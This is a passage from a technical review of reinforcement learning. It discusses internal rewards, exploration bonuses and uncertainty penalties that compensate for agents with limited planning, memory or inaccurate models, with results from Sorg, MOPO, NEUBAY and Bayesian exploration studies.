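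The scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This helps explain why the Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches. Increasing the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not improve the results. Part of the reason may be that the highest of 20 noisy scores is more likely than the highest of 6 to belong to an overrated step. Cinquin and colleagues mention another possibility, that the model did not produce better steps to choose from.

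Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model and its matching scorer, and did not train the scorer for any of the searches. Like Sorg's Sarsa values, the scorer therefore took no account of the planner. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a different method, *ReST-MCTS*, which trains both the model and the scorer on solutions found by tree search. It reportedly did better than choosing the best of several separate solutions. The additional training may account for much of that gain, so the result is compatible with those of Cinquin and colleagues.

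According to Wei and colleagues, Monte Carlo tree search often improves results by 10 to 40 percent in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. But the baseline is a single answer, and eight separate attempts would also improve on that.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes to score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.6 and another, in a different partial solution, raises it from 0.3 to 0.5. A search that ranks partial solutions by their current chance of success prefers the first, although that step did harm. This is the right choice if the estimates are exact and the search can keep only one partial solution. The change in the estimate is more useful for teaching a model which steps to take, because it separates the quality of the step from the quality of the partial solution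 before it.

*OASES* (2026) trains models that look up information before they answer, and rewards each lookup by how much it improves the model's ability to answer the original question. Over all the lookups, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, as potential-based rewards do without discounting. A planner that added them up could therefore correct a misjudged step no better than it could with a leaf evaluation.

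## An agent that cannot see or remember where its food is

In the second experiment of their 2010 paper on boundedness, Sorg and colleagues removed the limit on planning depth, but their agent still ate almost nothing because it could not see its food. Sampled planners, by contrast, go wrong because they examine too few paths.

The researchers used the same three corridors as in the experiment on short-sighted planners and again scored the agent by worms eaten per step. But the agent now saw the worm only when standing on it. Anywhere else, it observed only its location and whether it was hungry. It still learned its model by counting, and it treated each observation as the complete state. They compared four agents over 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

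| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0060 | 167 | 1,200 |
| Conventional | 0.0000086 | 116,000 | 1.7 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13.4 | 14,900 |
| Belief-state agent | 0.1153 | 8.7 | 23,060 |

With the best internal reward, the agent ate at 65 percent of the belief-state agent's rate. The conventional agent ate practically nothing, so the reward also closed 65 percent of the gap between the conventional and belief-state agents. Measured from the random agent, it closed 63 percent of the gap.

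### What the belief-state agent tracks

A belief state assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and the agent updates it after every observation. In this world, the belief state only needs to track where the worm could still be. After the agent eats a worm at the end of the top corridor, the next one is equally likely to be in the middle or the bottom corridor. The agent checks the middle corridor first because it is closer. If that is empty, the worm must be in the bottom corridor, and the agent goes straight there.

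This takes 6 or 11 steps, including eating, for an average of 8.5. The average is also 8.5 after a meal in the bottom corridor, and 9 after a meal in the middle one. Overall, a perfect searcher needs 8.67 steps per worm and eats 0.1154 worms per step, almost exactly the rate that Sorg and colleagues measured. An agent that can see the worm needs 6.3 steps, so an agent that can't see it needs over two more steps per worm, even with perfect memory.

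### Why the conventional agent does worse than chance

At first the conventional agent's model contains no reward, so all actions have equal value and the agent wanders at random until it finds and eats a worm. Until then the worm stays in one place, say at the end of the top corridor. The agent's counts therefore show a worm at the top end on some visits and never at the other two ends.

When the agent eats, the worm moves to one of those two ends, where the model gives it a probability of zero. The best plan under the model is to keep stepping out of the top dead end and back in, since by its counts each return has some chance of meeting a worm. Each empty return lowers the estimate but never brings it to zero. If the agent met a worm on its first arrival and found nothing on the next 99, the estimate is 1 in 100. Each try takes two steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the planner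 still values endless retrying at about a third of a worm. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because it only adds more of these imaginary chances.

The model's initial predictions make the top end even more attractive. Until the agent has tried an action in a given situation, the model predicts that the action will change nothing. The agent has been satiated for only one step, so it has tried only one action while satiated, and the model predicts that any of the other four would keep it satiated forever.

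Singh, Lewis and colleagues gave the same kinds of agent much shorter lives of 10,000 steps in a companion article from the same year, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The conventional agent ate 1.09 worms on average, the random agent 60.5, and the agent with the best internal reward 408.7. Twenty times as many steps raised the conventional agent's total only to 1.7, as one would expect if it usually gets stuck after its first meal. The random agent does better because it doesn't get stuck in one corridor.

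### Randomness in place of memory

A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation. In these corridors, every memoryless policy that always takes the same action after the same observation has a long-run rate of zero. The agent observes the same thing in the middle cell of a corridor on its way in as on its way out. If the policy moves it to the right from that cell, the agent never leaves the corridor again, and if the policy moves it to the left, the agent never reaches the end.

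The agent can solve this problem by choosing its direction at random in the middle cell. An agent that eats any worm it stands on and otherwise moves to a random neighboring cell, without walking into walls, eats a worm about every 44 steps. That is 0.023 worms per step, nearly four times the rate of the fully random agent. Small changes to the odds of each move improve this rate by almost nothing.

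Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, therefore proposed that a learner without memory should also consider policies that make random choices. Such policies are attractive because they require little computation. The alternative is to estimate the hidden state from memory, which Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, describe as notoriously demanding to compute.

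*Learning Policies with External Memory* surveys earlier work and reports that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems. But finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case. The survey also reports that Q-learning often does poorly in such problems because it treats the observation as the state. The conventional agent in the corridors also treats its observation as the state.

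### A reward that carries memory

The best internal reward that Sorg and colleagues found has a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the recency bonus. The bonus rewards the agent for taking an action it has not taken lately in its current situation. Because it depends on how long ago the agent took each action, the bonus adds information about the past that the agent's observations lack to its decisions.

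The model does not change. As in the earlier experiment, the agent replans at every step using its current bonuses. If it has just stepped out of an empty dead end and back in, the bonuses for doing so again are low, while the path to a corridor it has not entered for 20 steps offers a bonus of about 0.95 per step. Sorg attributes the large weight on recency to the model's errors, because the bonus has to outweigh false predictions of nearby food as well as encourage exploration.

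The agent with the bonus searches adequately but not efficiently. It needs 13.4 steps per worm, while an agent that patrolled the three corridors in a fixed order and ate whatever it found would need 9. Some of the difference probably comes from turns that the bonus leads the agent to waste on walls. In the 10,000-step lives, the agent with the bonus averaged only 0.041 worms per step. If this was the same agent, it took thousands of steps to reach its long-run rate.

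Potential-based shaping could not have helped the conventional agent. The agent plans without a depth limit, so it follows the optimal policy of its own model, which is to keep returning to the empty dead end. Adding a potential over observations leaves that policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping cannot produce the persistent change in behavior that this agent needs.

### Is it the reward or the memory?

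The agent with the recency bonus had information that the conventional agent lacked, although Sorg and colleagues present the experiment as a case of a reward that makes up for a poor representation of the state. The corridors have 15 possible observations and five actions, so the bonus requires the agent to store up to 75 time values, one for each pair of observation and action. The belief-state agent stores less because it needs to know only which of the three ends could still hold the worm, and there are at most seven possibilities. Sorg notes that belief states often far outnumber the original states, which makes planning with them computationally demanding, but this world has few belief states.

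A fairer comparison would give the conventional agent the same history as an observation. If it could observe which ends it had visited since its last meal, it would have all the relevant information about the worm's location, and an ordinary planner with the objective reward could learn to match the belief-state agent. The 75 raw times would be harder to use, because the same combination rarely recurs and a model based on counts would learn very slowly. Neither of the 2010 papers tested an agent of this kind, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the reward and how much from the stored history.

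The papers also include no agent that plans with the objective reward but sometimes acts at random. A little randomness would probably not have been enough. Suppose the agent takes a random action one step in ten and is stuck at the end of the top corridor. To get from that corridor's middle cell to the end of the next corridor, it needs four particular moves in a row, each against its plan and with a probability of 0.02. That happens about once in six million attempts, and 200,000 steps allow at most 100,000 attempts. With much more randomness, the agent would behave like the random one. The coin-tossing agent above eats less than a third as much as the agent with the recency bonus, so randomness is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

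Experiments with PGRD, a method that adjusts the reward while the agent acts, provide some evidence on both points. Sorg and colleagues tested it in their corridors with unreliable moves, this time with the worm hidden. The failed moves added some random exploration. Each agent ran for 5,000 steps, and the results are averages of 260 trials.

Among the agents that kept the objective reward, those that planned ahead did worse than those of depth 0, which eat a worm when they stand on one and otherwise wander. The failed moves therefore did not correct the planners' false predictions, at least within 5,000 steps.

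PGRD improved the results at every depth when the reward included recency features. The gain was small at depth 0 and much larger for agents that planned, and an agent of depth 6 did best. So planning with a wrong model became useful once the reward contained some history. Other agents in the thesis adjusted a table of rewards instead, as in the experiment with a visible worm. The table contained no information about the past, and adjusting it helped little or not at all. This suggests that the improvement came from the memory in the reward and not just from the freedom to change the reward.

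### Novelty bonuses for networks with memory

Current agents for partially observable tasks often use recurrent neural networks. Such a network keeps a set of internal numbers that it updates at every step, and training shapes what these numbers retain. Researchers often add a bonus for novelty within an episode. One such bonus, E3B, compares the current observation with the earlier ones in the same episode. If each position counts as a separate feature, the bonus for a position that the agent has already visited n times is

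$$\frac{1}{n+\lambda}$$

where λ is a positive constant. The count starts again in each episode. Another bonus, NovelD, pays only on the first visit in an episode, and only for moves to places that are more novel over the agent's whole training.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested both bonuses with five kinds of memory network and one network without memory. In MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid. Each step off the path sends it back, but the path stays the same until the episode ends, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can avoid repeating them. In MemoryS13, the agent must look at an object near the start and later choose the matching branch at a junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. The table gives the share of successful episodes, averaged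 over ten training runs.

| Network | MysteryPath, no bonus | MysteryPath, E3B | MemoryS13, no bonus | MemoryS13, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

On MysteryPath, the bonus made the agent without memory perform worse, whereas in the corridors a similar bonus multiplied the amount of food that an agent without memory got. A reward can stand in for memory only if the agent consults it while acting. The planner in the corridors reads its current bonuses before every action, so the stored times directly influence where it goes. The networks of Malegaonkar and colleagues receive the bonus only as a training signal and have no access to the record of visited places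 when they choose an action. They can learn that new places are worth visiting, but they need their own memory to know which places are new.

The test procedure may also have contributed to the agent's near-zero score. Malegaonkar and colleagues switched off the policies' randomness during testing, and a memoryless policy may depend on that randomness, as it does in the corridors.

On MysteryPath, the networks that scored highest with a bonus also gained the most from it, so better memory did not make the bonuses redundant. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus amplifies differences in memory capacity. Their third task, in which the agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse order, makes this harder to accept as a general rule. GRU and LSTM succeeded about 90 percent of the time and RetNet never did, although RetNet gained ten times as much from E3B on MysteryPath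 as GRU did. Evidently, a network's memory can work well for one task and be useless for another. Neither bonus had a substantial effect on the third task, where the agent's actions cannot change which symbols it sees.

On MemoryS13, the bonus mainly helped networks that otherwise did no better than guessing. It helped them less when the field of view was seven by seven cells instead of three by three. With the wider view, GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored 0.67 to 0.76 without a bonus and 0.96 with E3B. GatedDeltaNet already scored 0.94 without a bonus and gained nothing from it.

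Whether a bonus helps also depends on the designer's reward. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded the agent with 0.1 for each step of progress along the hidden path, RetNet reached 0.75 without a bonus and 0.61 with E3B. E3B also made three of the other four memory networks worse. NovelD, which gives bonuses less often, did less harm and raised GatedDeltaNet from 0.67 to 0.82.

In another version, each step off the path reduced the agent's reward by 1/128. Reaching the goal still gave a reward of 1, so even 30 missteps would have taken away less than a quarter of that. But without a bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero. The agents learned to stay in known safe cells until the episode ended after 128 steps. With either bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet recovered to success rates between 0.55 and 0.59, even though NovelD's bonus per step was only about 0.3 times the penalty for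 a misstep.

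## An agent with an inaccurate model of its world

An agent that cannot see its food builds a false model of the whole corridor world. In two further experiments from their 2010 paper, Sorg and colleagues studied an agent whose learned model was accurate except in one small part of the grid. This agent always saw the worm and planned without a depth limit. The best internal reward made it stay away from the part its model got wrong.

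The agent observes its location, the worm's location and its own hunger. A complete model would store a prediction for every combination of the three. To save space, the agent uses a factored model, which predicts each observation separately and multiplies the probabilities:

$$\hat{T}(o'|o,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{3} \hat{T}_i\bigl(o'_i \,\big|\, o_{\pi(i)}, a\bigr)$$

Here o′ᵢ is the next value of observation i, and o with subscript π(i) denotes the current observations the model uses to predict it. The model predicts the agent's next location from its current location and action, without the worm's location or anything from the past. These assumptions suited the original corridors, but each of the two new worlds violates one of them.

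### The dark room and the fan

In the first world, Dark Room, the worm appears alternately in the top right and bottom right corners. The short route between them passes through a dark room of two cells, and the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both cells. One move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction.

A step up or down inside the room leaves the reading unchanged, so the agent, going by its counts, treats the step as having no effect. But the agent has left the room sometimes at the top and sometimes at the bottom, so its model gives each exit some probability. The conventional agent therefore keeps walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other side eventually. If the model puts this chance at one half and each try takes two steps, the agent expects to cross in four steps on average, which looks better than a ten-step detour.

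In reality, the conventional agent crosses to the other half only by slipping inside the room. If slips go in all four directions equally often, about one step in 40 inside the room leads to the other half, so the agent crosses about once every 80 steps. It averaged one worm every 72 steps, while the agent that took the long way around averaged one every 11.

In the second world, Windy, the worm again alternates between two places, and a large fan in the bottom middle cell always blows away from the worm. In the fan's cell, 95 percent of actions fail, and the agent lands on the side away from the worm. The agent's model ignores the worm's location when it predicts the next cell, so it mixes experience from both wind directions and predicts a fair chance of getting through. The conventional agent keeps pushing against the wind, although walking around would be faster.

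### A penalty for errors that persist

Sorg and colleagues added a reward feature that measures how wrong the model has recently been. For each prediction, the agent keeps a running error ρ, which starts at zero. After each step, it computes the latest error δ, which is 1 − T̂ᵢ for the outcome that occurred and −T̂ᵢ for every outcome that did not, and updates

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + 0.1\,(\delta - \rho), \qquad \phi_\delta = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\rho_i^2$$

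The feature φ_δ is the average of the squared running errors for the three observations.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 that the agent will leave the dark room at the top, and the agent does. Then δ is 0.5 and ρ rises from 0 to 0.05. If the agent comes out at the top again and the prediction has hardly changed, ρ rises to 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.095. After 20 such exits in a row, ρ is about 0.44. If the other two predictions are correct, the feature is then 0.44² / 3, or about 0.064.

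If the exit were random, like a coin toss, δ would be 0.5 and −0.5 equally often. The errors would mostly cancel, and the feature would average about 0.004. Averaging the errors before squaring lets the agent distinguish a wrong model from chance. If it squared each error first, it would get 0.25 in both cases.

The length of the average also matters. The model consists of lifetime frequencies, so its errors cancel over a whole life, even in the dark room. A moving average over roughly the last ten visits reveals the fault only because the outcomes come in long runs. If the agent changed sides after every visit, the feature would largely miss the fault.

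### Why the agent also needs a bonus

Every model starts out wrong, so an agent that avoids prediction errors might never learn. As before, the model predicts that an untried move will change nothing, so the first success produces an error of 1 and leaves a running error of 0.1. The running error falls only if the agent returns, when each correct prediction reduces it by a tenth.

Sorg and colleagues therefore added a second feature,

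$$\phi_n = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{n_i+1}$$

where nᵢ is the number of times the agent has taken the action under the observations that the model uses to predict observation i. With the best weights for Dark Room, an entirely new action earns 0.047, about 15 times the penalty that one complete surprise about the agent's location leaves behind. After 100 tries the bonus is below 0.0005. The penalty for a running error of 0.5 is still 0.08.

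Unlike the recency bonus in the worm corridors, this bonus can fade, because the agent needs to learn its model only once. But when the agent stops visiting the dark room, the running error for that room stops changing. If someone then switched on a light there, the agent would probably keep avoiding the room, since the bonus would be too small to bring it back.

### Results in the two worlds

The table gives the weights and the worms eaten per step, averaged over 200 lives of 200,000 steps.

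| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on model error | Weight on rare actions | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random agent) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
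| Best agent that avoids the trap | | | | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The best internal reward closed 99 percent of the gap to the reference agent in Dark Room and 96 percent in Windy. The Dark Room figure overstates how well the reward compensates for the inaccurate model. Sorg notes in his thesis that an agent with a belief state would probably walk through the room, so the reference score is only a lower bound on the best achievable score.

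The conventional agent's results vary widely between lives. Its margin of error is 31 times as wide as that of the best internal reward in Dark Room and 21 times as wide in Windy. An agent that always pushed against the fan would need over 40 steps per worm, but the conventional agent's average rate was one worm every 30 steps, so some conventional agents must have walked around the fan for at least part of their lives.

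Each reward also worked well in the other world, and so did the rounded weights. Sorg and colleagues call this a small, preliminary illustration that such rewards can carry over. The two searches had found almost the same weights, so this result mainly shows that the weights don't need precise tuning. The worlds also share their most important feature, a trap with a safe way around it. If the only way to the worm led past the fan, the same penalty might keep the agent from eating.

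The researchers did not compare the penalty with giving the agent a better model. In Windy, a model that used the worm's location to predict the agent's next cell would remove the fault and only double the size of one table. In Dark Room, a better model would require the agent to remember which half of the room it was in. The penalty's advantage is that the designer does not have to know in advance where the model will fail.

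### A reward that overrides the model

A reward with enough freedom can make up for any model, however bad. This follows from the proof by Sorg and colleagues, in their paper on PGRD, that a table of rewards can produce any policy in a planner of unlimited depth. Let C(o, a) be any table of scores that ranks the actions as the designer would like. The reward

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} \hat{T}(o'|o,a)\,\max_{b} C(o',b)$$

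makes the planner's values equal to C, because it subtracts in advance what the model will add. Suppose that C is 1 for the right action after each observation and 0 for the others. The largest score is then 1 everywhere, so with γ = 0.95 the reward is 0.05 for right actions and −0.95 for all others, whatever the model predicts.

The researchers tested this in the worm corridors by giving the planners a fixed model that lacked the walls between the corridors. PGRD started with random rewards close to zero, because starting with the objective reward led to very poor exploration. Agents at every planning depth eventually reached the best possible rate, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The agent of depth 0, which ignored the model, learned fastest, and deeper planning slowed learning. The penalty in Dark Room needs only three weights because it lets the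 agent keep planning with the model wherever the model's predictions are good.

### When prediction errors deserve a reward

Sorg likens the penalty to anxiety. Rewards for curiosity often have the opposite sign, so the agent gains reward for what it fails to predict. The right sign depends on why the prediction failed.

| Cause of the error | Effect of more visits | Suitable reward for visiting |
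|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The error shrinks | A bonus |
| Chance in the world | The error stays, but the model's probabilities are correct | Neither |
| A false assumption in the model | The error stays and misleads the planner | A penalty, if there is another way |

A curious agent that earns the squared error of each prediction gets 0.25 for every toss of a fair coin, so it can keep watching coin tosses forever, just as it can with the randomly changing television. Rewarding the signed moving average instead would remove most of this reward for noise, but it would give the agent a reason to stay in the dark room, where the average never settles near zero.

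In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) separate uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by chance. They argue that an exploring agent should seek out only the first, because that is where it can gain knowledge. Their algorithm can use an estimate of this first kind of uncertainty as a bonus when the agent is exploring, or as a penalty when it must learn from a fixed set of data. But this estimate would not detect the fault in Dark Room, where the agent's model is still wrong after thousands of visits have given it plenty of data about the room.

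### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience. Its model may be badly wrong about situations the data do not cover, and a planner seeking high rewards will tend to favor situations where the model's errors make rewards look high. An agent that was still exploring would go there and discover the mistake, but an offline agent cannot.

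Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore train the agent inside the learned model with the reward

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error and λ is a weight. The agent has no opportunity to improve its model, so this reward does not need the second feature from Dark Room.

The theory assumes that u is at least as large as the true distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next state. If λ is also large enough, the true return of any policy differs from its return in the model by at most λ times ε_u(π), the discounted sum of u that policy π is expected to collect in the model. Subtracting the penalty therefore gives a lower bound on the true return. MOPO chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, π̂, and Yu and colleagues prove that

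$$\eta(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\,\bigl\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)\bigr\}$$

where η is the true return. The factor 2 arises because the model may underrate a good policy by λε_u(π), and the penalty then takes away the same amount again. The policy that produced the data should have a small ε_u, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

The weight λ in the theorem is too large for practical use. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the general form of the bound requires λ = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99. An estimated error of 0.01 then subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, which nearly cancels even the maximum reward of 1. Yu and colleagues instead treat λ as a setting to tune. They also replace u with a rough estimate, the largest standard deviation that any of several neural networks predicts for the next state and reward. This estimate has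 no guarantee. Luis and colleagues classify it as a measure of randomness. It can therefore penalize a place that is noisy but well understood.

The penalty still helped in tests by Yu and colleagues. They used 12 sets of recorded data from three simulated walking and running robots, and scaled the scores so that 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert performance. MOPO beat the same kind of learner without the penalty on 11 of the 12 sets, with an average score of 36.7 compared to 23.5. In another test, the data came from a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the researchers changed the reward to favor running at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 under the new reward. MOPO scored 2,531, and the learner without the penalty scored 14.

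The exception among the 12 was a hopping robot whose data included expert behavior. MOPO scored 24 there, compared with 56 for the learner without the penalty and 112 for simple imitation of the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise describes MOPO as often unable to recover expert performance when the data contain it.

Later work has applied the method to robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalizes uncertainty from missing data and combines the penalty with a different learning algorithm. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeats this set-up with several penalty weights. Without a penalty, the robot's policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states, and strengthening the penalty reduced both.

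### Dropping the penalty

A penalty for uncertainty also keeps the agent away from good options that are missing from the data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with two slot-machine arms. The recorded data cover only one arm, which pays half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls that arm, even if the other pays much more. They instead train an agent with memory in many plausible models, without a penalty. This agent tries the unknown arm briefly and then keeps to the better one, so it loses a little reward if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

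Ni and colleagues' full method, NEUBAY, trains an agent in 100 learned models. They also added a penalty to it and varied the penalty's weight. The table gives average scores on four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
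| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties hurt performance in every group. The comparison favors the agent without a penalty, because the researchers had tuned the other settings for that agent. Some gains were also much larger than the averages suggest. On one set of hopping data, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. On the D4RL tasks in the first row, the best method with built-in caution scored 83.6, compared with 80.1 for NEUBAY and 70.3 for MOPO. NEUBAY did best with data from poor policies and worst with narrow data from fairly good ones. That fits the slot-machine example, where trying something new helps if the recorded behavior leaves much to improve.

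NEUBAY still uses its uncertainty estimate, but to decide where to end an imagined path. It stops when the uncertainty exceeds the highest uncertainty found in the data, then adds a learned estimate of the rewards beyond that point.

### Planning less far with a poor model

Another remedy is to shorten the planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues analyzed this in 2015 for a designer who judges the agent with one discount factor and lets it plan with a smaller one. *POMRL* (2022) describes their bound on the loss, which has two parts. The first comes from giving later rewards less weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent plans with γ = 0.9 when the designer uses 0.99, this part is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) − 1/(1 − 0.9) = 90, out of a possible total reward of 100. The second comes from errors in the model and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

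*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains the second part as a kind of overfitting. With a higher discount factor, more policies can be optimal for some possible model, so the planner has more opportunities to fit the model's mistakes. The paper repeats an experiment by Jiang and colleagues on randomly generated worlds. Intermediate discount factors did best, and the best discount factor rose as the model improved. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the bounds to agents that cannot see the full state, provided the number of states is finite.

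A shorter horizon reduces the weight of all distant predictions equally, which suits errors spread over the whole model. In Dark Room it would make matters worse. The agent can walk around the room in ten steps or try to cross it, and its model wrongly gives it a one-half chance of getting across every two steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the other side is worth 0.90 by the detour and 0.96 by the imagined crossing. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.35 and 0.68, so the agent with the shorter horizon has an even stronger reason to keep entering the room. A penalty on the room, by contrast, makes only the false route less attractive.

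Ni and colleagues found that stopping imagined paths early can also lower performance. When NEUBAY stopped paths at a stricter limit, which only 90 percent of recorded steps met, its average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. This is compatible with the result of Jiang and colleagues, because their shorter horizon gives less weight to later rewards, while NEUBAY replaces those rewards with a learned estimate. The estimate tends to be too high, and the agent relies on it more when paths stop earlier. With the looser limit, many paths ran for 64 to 512 steps, so discounting reduced the effect of the estimate's error.

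## Exploration bonuses as a substitute for Bayes-optimal planning

In Dark Room and Windy, more data could not correct the agent's model. When a model is wrong only because the agent has seen too little, exploring will improve it, and the agent has to decide how much reward to give up in order to explore. Bayesian reinforcement learning gives an exact answer, but computing it is impractical in all but a few simple worlds. Several researchers have instead added a reward for actions whose effects are uncertain, so that a simple planner also explores.

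### Planning over states and beliefs

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each world it might be in. After every step, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The current probabilities are its belief, b. Here the belief is about the rules of the world, such as where each action leads, whereas in the corridors it was about the worm's location.

The Bayes-optimal agent plans over pairs of state and belief:

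$$Q^*(s,b,a) = R_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_b(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',b',a')$$

R_b and T_b are the expected reward and the transition probabilities, averaged over all possible worlds according to b. b′ is the agent's belief after it sees the result of its action. Better information allows better choices later, so the optimal values already include the benefit of learning. The agent therefore explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, without a separate reward for exploring.

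Bayes-optimal planning takes so much computation because there are so many possible beliefs. Almost every observation produces a new one, so the same combination of state and belief rarely recurs. In a world with five states and two actions, where any action might lead to any state, a search ten steps deep has (5 × 2)¹⁰ paths, or ten billion. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, mention one exception, a row of slot machines, which has an efficient exact solution method. That method does not extend to worlds with several states.

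A common shortcut is to plan in the average model. The planner uses R_b and T_b but keeps b in place of b′ on the right-hand side. The agent still updates its belief after each real step, but it plans as if it will never learn anything more. In the world with five states and two actions, the planner then computes only ten values.

### What the average model leaves out

Suppose an agent has ten pulls on two slot-machine arms. The safe arm always pays 0.6. The other pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely.

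In the average model, the uncertain arm yields 0.5 points per pull. Ten pulls would yield 5 points, compared with 6 from the safe arm, so the planner pulls the safe arm all ten times. It never observes a reward from the uncertain arm, so its belief never changes.

The Bayes-optimal agent tries the uncertain arm first. Half the time it gets 1 and stays with that arm, for a total of 10. Otherwise it gets nothing, switches to the safe arm, and ends with 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The average is 7.7, so the chance to learn is worth 1.7 points.

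An added reward can make up for the omission. With a bonus of 0.2 for the uncertain arm, the average-model planner values that arm at 0.7 per pull and tries it. If the bonus disappears as soon as the agent knows what the arm pays, the agent then makes the same choices as the Bayes-optimal one. In general, the planner computes

$$\tilde{Q}_b(s,a) = R_b(s,a) + \hat{R}_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_b(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde{Q}_b(s',a')$$

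where R̂_b is the exploration bonus. The internal reward is the objective reward plus this bonus. It compensates for a planner that ignores its own future learning, and the planning takes hardly more computation than before.

### Three bonuses and their guarantees

The bonuses differ in how they measure uncertainty. Kolter and Ng, like Strehl and Littman (2008), use n, the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) uses the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the action's next state and reward. The designer chooses the weight β in all three methods.

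| Bonus | Proposed by | Agent does nearly as well as |
|---|---|---|
| β / (1 + n) | Kolter and Ng | The Bayes-optimal agent |
| β / √n | Strehl and Littman | The best policy for the true environment |
| β × standard deviation of the belief | Sorg and colleagues | The best policy for the true environment |

Each guarantee holds with high probability, but allows exceptions on a number of steps polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and actions. These exceptions can come at any time.

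Eventually matching the best policy for the true environment is a more demanding standard than Bayes-optimality, because the agent has to keep exploring until it is nearly certain it has found that policy. A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring once it expects to lose more reward by exploring than the information would gain, even if that leaves it with an inferior policy forever.

Kolter and Ng prove that any bonus that fades faster than 1/√n can fail by the stricter standard. Their example again has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise, and the other always pays slightly less than 0.75. After n pulls, the random arm's average payoff is typically off by about 0.43/√n. A bonus of 1/n soon becomes smaller than this error. If unlucky pulls then push the random arm's estimated payoff plus its bonus below the fixed arm's payoff, the agent switches to the fixed arm, learns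 nothing more about the random one, and never goes back.

With β = 1, Kolter and Ng's formula gives a fixed payoff of about 0.703 and a probability of at least 15 percent that the agent ends up on the wrong arm. If it does, it loses 0.047 per pull, about 6 percent of what it could earn. Kolter and Ng call the setting fairly extreme and point out that the loss is small even there.

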